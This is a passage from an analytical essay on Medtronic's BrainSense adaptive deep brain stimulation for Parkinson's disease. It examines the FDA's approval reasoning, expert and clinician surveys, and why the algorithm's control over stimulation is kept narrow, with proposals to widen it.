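| Parameter | Medtronic chose amplitude; the clinician sets the pulse rate, pulse width and contacts | Change the amplitude |
| Range | The clinician | Use any amplitude within the limits |
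| Speed | The clinician, starting from Medtronic's defaults | Follow the programmed timing |
| Stopping | The patient or the clinician | Nothing, unless the lower limit is 0 mA |
| Changing the rules | Medtronic, with the FDA's approval; the clinician can change the settings | Nothing |

BrainSense aDBS targets a certain level of alpha-beta power, which is only a proxy for how well the patient is doing. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that ADAPT-PD participants were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode with worse "on" time as one with better "on" time, and suggest that patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain times of day or a greater sense of control. The implant measures none of these directly.

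Clinicians can choose how fast the current changes, but in the trial they often kept Medtronic's defaults. According to the FDA, they kept the default ramp-up time for 65% of leads in single-threshold mode and 72% in dual-threshold mode, and the default ramp-down time for 82% and 73%, respectively. Medtronic therefore has more influence over the treatment than one would expect from the long list of adjustable settings.

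Medtronic can also change the software in implants that patients already have. Its application to the FDA included a way to update the firmware of Percept PC devices without surgery, and it planned to install a version the agency had already approved. The control rule can't change on its own, but Medtronic could replace it if the FDA agreed.

### The FDA's reasoning

The FDA began from the position that DBS itself had not changed, because an aDBS implant sends the same kind of pulses to the same brain targets in the same group of patients. It therefore accepted the earlier evidence on cDBS and listed the same potential adverse effects for both treatments. Medtronic's application contained no new animal studies.

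The FDA compared the new element, automatic adjustment, with patient control, which it already allowed. Many patients can use their handset to raise or lower the amplitude within limits their clinician has set. "Like the patient control limits," the agency wrote, the adaptive range has upper and lower ends that the clinician defines.

The patient's own control over stimulation is a good comparison for the size of the dose the algorithm can deliver. If both have the same limits, the algorithm can deliver only amplitudes that the patient could have chosen. But a patient usually changes the setting because of symptoms, knows about the change and can reverse it. The algorithm responds to a brain signal that may be wrong, and it keeps adjusting stimulation while the patient is asleep.

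The algorithm can also change stimulation far more often than a person would. In single-threshold mode, the current can rise and fall in less than two seconds, so it could in principle do so tens of thousands of times a day. Patients who adjust their own stimulation do so a few times a day, so experience with them can't show whether such frequent changes are safe.

The FDA required a clinical trial. It handled the application as a "panel-track supplement", a category for significant changes that need substantial clinical data. Despite the name, the agency did not consult its advisory panel, saying that the application largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed. The FDA uses the same wording in many of its summaries, so it is weak evidence of how new the agency considered the algorithm.

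The agency concluded that the trial was too limited to show definitively that aDBS was more effective than cDBS, and that it was unclear which patients would benefit. It approved aDBS because some carefully selected patients might. This standard is reasonable for an optional feature of an implant that patients already have, because anyone who does badly can go back to cDBS, but it would be much harder to justify brain surgery on the same evidence.

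The FDA then listed six ways to manage the remaining risks:

- Patients can pause aDBS if they have side effects or poor symptom control.
- Clinicians should select patients carefully and allow enough time for setup.
- Patients should have regular follow-up visits, especially in the first two months.
- Patients should be able to get unscheduled appointments promptly.
- Everyone involved should know that some patients will have to stop aDBS.
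- Clinicians should teach patients and caregivers about the risks and how to manage side effects.

All six require a person to act. None relies on the algorithm to detect its own mistakes.

In its overall conclusion, the FDA called the patient's ability to pause "an important consideration", but patients can only pause if they know how. In *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson's disease in India*, 46 of 50 clinicians said they taught patients to check the battery at the first programming session. Only 23 taught them to adjust their settings, and 23 taught them to switch between groups of settings. The question was about DBS in general, and clinicians may teach the pause later, when they turn on aDBS. Still, some patients with a pause button may not have practiced using it.

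### What experts and patients think

Guidetti, Bocci and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, asked 21 DBS experts to rate 42 statements about adaptive DBS. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. Consensus required at least 80% of the panel to choose the same point on a five-point scale.

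After three rounds, the panel had reached a consensus on 17 statements. The most relevant results were:

| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic programming is safe if stimulation has upper and lower limits | 90% agreed |
| aDBS is safe | 85% agreed |
| aDBS requires a high level of expertise | 80% strongly agreed |
| Fast adaptation is better, or worse, than slow adaptation | 90% were undecided |

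The statement about automatic programming within limits was the only technical one to reach consensus by the second round. This suggests that experts are comfortable with automation inside a fixed range, but it doesn't show what the panel thought of automatic programming without limits.

The panel was also unlikely to represent ordinary neurologists. Eight of its members sat on the committee that wrote the questionnaire, and the researchers recruited that committee through the lead authors' network. No statement reached consensus in the first round, and some experts may have moved toward the majority because they saw the group's answers.

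Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all from aDBS trials, by phone or video for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*. The trials covered Parkinson's disease and five other conditions, including depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

In these interviews, 65% of the researchers raised concerns about automatic adjustment and programming, and 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. More discussed data privacy (91%) and safety (83%). These figures count researchers who brought up a concern and don't measure how many wanted to restrict the algorithm.

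Much of the concern was about the signal. Researchers worried that a poorly validated biomarker could make a device stimulate too much or too little, and that patients might not notice. One researcher asked how well validated a biomarker must be before a device can use it to adjust treatment in real time. A person with these concerns could still support giving an algorithm more control once it had a better signal.

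Another researcher thought that patients' ability to switch to conventional stimulation substantially reduced the concern about control. But some of the researchers wanted to limit patients' control. They feared that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder might overuse DBS, because DBS for that disorder can stimulate part of the brain's reward system. Others wanted to limit doctors' control, for example by requiring the patient's permission before a clinician could access the device.

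There is less evidence on what patients want. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most patients on open-loop DBS preferred their clinician, rather than themselves, to have primary control of the settings. Those patients were choosing between two people, so their answers don't show whether they would have trusted an algorithm.

Clinicians seem keen to try aDBS but less sure that it will help. In the Indian survey, which ran from September to December 2025, 45 of the 50 clinicians intended to use it in routine practice, but only 24 said it would definitely affect outcomes. Another 22 said "maybe" and four could not comment.

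The survey's 42 users of BrainSense, Medtronic's sensing technology, also had mixed views on a feature that compares the brain signal with thresholds. Seventeen found it useful for spotting overtreatment or undertreatment, 13 found it occasionally useful, nine did not find it useful, and three had not heard of it. Since aDBS depends on the same kind of comparison, these doubts may be a better guide to future use than a general intention to try aDBS. The researchers deliberately recruited experienced programmers, so less experienced ones could be less enthusiastic.

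### Uptake since approval

There appears to be no public count of aDBS users. In April 2026, Koeglsperger and colleagues wrote that its clinical uptake was still at an early stage. Two months later, Florin and Kühn wrote in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson disease* (2026) that regulatory approval had brought aDBS into routine practice, but that challenges remained.

Access to aDBS is growing. Stam, Hubers and colleagues (2025) presented a conference abstract on the first patients to receive it as part of routine care at Amsterdam UMC. In May 2026, Medtronic (2026) announced that it had a license for aDBS in Canada. But approval is a poor measure of how many clinics offer a treatment.

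Clinicians' stated reasons for using aDBS are often practical. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that many prefer dual-threshold mode because it has fewer programming constraints and resembles cDBS when its limits are narrow. The main reasons for caution are unreliable signals, the extra work of calibration and the difficulty of predicting who will benefit.

Medtronic's publicity article *Reading your brain waves to treat a debilitating disease* (2025) is much more enthusiastic. In it, Philip Starr, a neurosurgeon at the University of California San Francisco, describes aDBS as a dream that has become real. But the article also says that patients may need several extra programming visits in the first few months.

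The published opinions also come from a small community. Starr co-wrote the Delphi study. Andrea Kühn, a neurologist in Berlin, co-wrote that study, the trial report by Busch and colleagues, the review by Koeglsperger and colleagues, and the article with Florin. These specialists know the treatment best, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups.

### Why the algorithm's role is so small

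Distrust of algorithms may not be the main reason doctors and regulators limit the algorithm's authority. If it were, they would probably set stricter limits for an algorithm than for a person, and clinicians would be reluctant to use aDBS. Neither is clearly true. Patients who adjust their own stimulation also have limits, and the approved software allows a far wider adaptive range than clinicians used in ADAPT-PD. Most of the clinicians in the Indian survey want to use aDBS.

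The algorithm can't change its own thresholds. Distrust could better explain this restriction, but even someone who trusted algorithms in general could object to this one setting its own target, because it has no information about whether the patient feels better.

Physiology better explains the stimulation limits. If they reflect how the brain responds to current, they should vary between patients, with the lower limit just above the level where symptoms return and the upper limit just below the level where side effects begin. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD chose the limits in roughly this way, and the ranges varied widely. A careful neurologist adjusting the current by hand would stay within much the same range.

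Clinicians should also stay involved because beta activity is a weak guide to symptom severity. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, it accounts for only about 17% to 20% of the variation in severity between patients. They caution that aDBS relies on changes in beta activity within one patient, which may follow symptoms more closely. Still, a clinician who examines the patient has much more information than the implant does.

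Medtronic may also have kept the change small to make approval easier. It reused as much of its approved product as it could, as a company with this aim would. If the controller had also changed the pulse rate or the contacts, the FDA would have found it harder to treat the therapy as unchanged. This shows that the narrow design helped with approval, but not that Medtronic chose it for that reason. The same feature was on sale in Japan long before the FDA approved it, and academic researchers had already built controllers that changed only the strength of stimulation. The design had technical advantages regardless of the FDA's rules.

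There is little direct evidence that liability influenced aDBS, and it was not among the eight main themes that Muñoz and colleagues found in their interviews. Still, fear of lawsuits would encourage a design in which an identifiable person is responsible for each important setting. BrainSense aDBS fits this description, because the clinician enters the limits and thresholds. In the United States, clinicians may have more reason to worry about lawsuits than the manufacturer does. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device with premarket approval if the company met the FDA's requirements.

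Lack of time would lead clinicians to keep default settings, choose the simpler mode and offer aDBS to relatively few patients. The evidence supports the first two effects. In the Indian survey, 40 of 50 clinicians allowed no more than 90 minutes to program a patient with leads on both sides, leaving little time to find thresholds as well. Seventeen clinicians saw potential in a current-steering tool but wanted more training. The researchers attributed hesitation over such tools mainly to time, training and disruption to the clinic, rather than to a dislike of the technology.

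Medtronic's BrainSense aDBS algorithm automates the small adjustments during the day but leaves the slowest work, finding the right settings, to clinicians. Time pressure can't easily explain this design, because a company whose main aim was to save clinicians time would have automated more of the setup.

Finally, there may be too little evidence of benefit to justify giving the algorithm a larger role. This would explain why aDBS is optional and why the FDA emphasized careful patient selection. In that case, a clear advantage in large blinded trials should make regulators and clinicians willing to give the algorithm more control. If they remained unwilling, distrust would become a more convincing explanation.

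On present evidence, physiology explains the limits on the algorithm well, and the modest trial results explain why aDBS is optional. Distrust may have contributed, but both can be explained without it.

### Do tight limits waste the benefit of automation?

A critic could argue that this much supervision defeats the purpose of aDBS. If the current limits are very close together, aDBS is almost the same as cDBS, but the patient still needs a usable signal and the clinic has to calibrate the thresholds. Narrow limits are also worst for the patients who most need the current to change during the day.

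Programming aDBS took an average of 7.8 extra visits per Berlin patient. If aDBS then saved each patient two visits a year, it would take almost four years to make up for them. Koeglsperger and colleagues think that aDBS may eventually reduce programming time if the signal is stable and the algorithm suits the patient, but they note that no large trial has compared its time or cost with that of conventional DBS.

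The critic is also right that some symptoms may need a different kind of controller. Klocke and colleagues note that freezing of gait often happens when a patient starts walking, turns or has to think about something else. A controller that adjusts only the amplitude, using a band and threshold that a clinician chose in advance, may miss many of these episodes. But they also conclude that freezing has no robust brain signal. A wider range would not help an algorithm that can't detect when an episode is about to start.

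Wider limits would also let the algorithm make larger errors, which is the best reply to the critic. The patient in Tomorrow Edition, who had long been a strong supporter of aDBS, writes that his stimulation kept dropping to its lower limit, an amplitude he considered appropriate for sleep. With a wider range, it could have dropped even further.

His case shows a weakness in using one lower limit for the whole day. A limit low enough for sleep may be too low for an active afternoon. Separate limits for day and night could solve this without giving the algorithm a wider range at either time, though they would have to allow for patients who are awake at night.

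Patients in ADAPT-PD needed visits mostly early on, because side effects were concentrated in the setup period. It makes sense to supervise patients closely at first and then less often if they remain well. The case for keeping the same schedule for years is weaker when a patient's settings rarely change.

### Proposals to give algorithms more control

Researchers are trying to automate the choice of stimulation settings, which clinicians now program by hand. *Validation of automated image-guided programming in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease* tested software that used brain images to choose settings that aimed stimulation at the upper outer part of the subthalamic nucleus and away from two neighboring structures.

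In the second part of the study, 13 patients switched from settings that clinicians had chosen by hand, with the help of images, to the automated settings. Three developed tremor soon afterwards, and the researchers returned them to their earlier settings after a movement test. The other ten went home, but all used their handsets to switch back within two weeks. The average movement score, where higher is worse, was 15.5 on the manual settings and 18.3 an hour after the change. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

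The result is discouraging, but it has limits. The patients were used to their manual settings, which may have made the new ones feel worse, and everyone had switched back before the planned one-month assessment, so it could not take place. The software also relied on anatomy, and a program that used brain signals or symptoms might do better. The study does clearly show the value of having a tested setting to return to, because the software chose poor settings for some patients and they were able to switch back within days.

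Another approach is to let the controller respond to what the patient is doing. The 2026 study of activity-dependent aDBS included brain recordings from 35 people and tests of the treatment in four others. Some participants did better with more stimulation while walking, and others with less. In *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*, a Stimulating Brains interview, the neural engineer Eduardo Moraud describes a patient who raised his own stimulation by hand because he felt that he walked better with it.

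A controller that detected walking could adjust the stimulation current automatically. This would give the algorithm more authority than it has in BrainSense aDBS, because it would have to recognize an activity and apply the right adjustment for that patient. A clinician would still need to establish in advance whether each patient should get more current or less while walking. Researchers have tested such a controller only briefly and under supervision.

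A more advanced controller could update its own thresholds. Koeglsperger and colleagues place automated tuning after more basic work, such as finding out who benefits and simplifying calibration. They treat control based on artificial intelligence as a longer-term goal and want such algorithms to be transparent and interpretable, with fallback options and a continuing role for patients.

Automatic thresholds could help because a patient's signal drifts, but a simple version could go wrong. Suppose an implant reset its thresholds every month so that a quarter of recent readings were above the upper one and a quarter were below the lower one, much as the Berlin team did at setup. If a patient started with thresholds of 100 and 200, and the disease then got worse and every reading doubled, the new thresholds would be 200 and 400. A reading of 300 would once have raised the current, but now the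 implant would leave the current unchanged even though the disease had worsened.

To reduce this risk, the software could suggest new thresholds and wait for a clinician to approve them. It could also make small changes by itself, but stop and alert the clinic if the thresholds moved more than, say, 20% from their original values. In either case, the clinician would still control the stimulation limits. This fits the condition that Guidetti and colleagues put to their panel, since the intensity would still have an upper and a lower limit.

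Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a manufacturer's plan for specific future modifications along with the device itself. Medtronic could in principle use this route to seek approval for automatic threshold updates within stated bounds, with evidence that they were safe.

Some proposals would also give patients more say. One researcher told Muñoz and colleagues that an implant could alert patients before reducing the current in response to detected dyskinesia, so that they could override the change. Such alerts would be impractical in single-threshold mode, which can change the current every second or so, and would be annoying if they were frequent. They could work for the slower changes in dual-threshold mode, perhaps only for unusually large ones.

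Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest using patients' ratings to help guide aDBS. They cite studies in which patients reliably guided how their stimulators were programmed by marking how they felt on a simple scale. Ratings are too infrequent to control stimulation from minute to minute, but clinicians could use them to check whether the thresholds were right. If a patient repeatedly reported feeling worse while beta power was on target, the clinician would have good reason to change the target.
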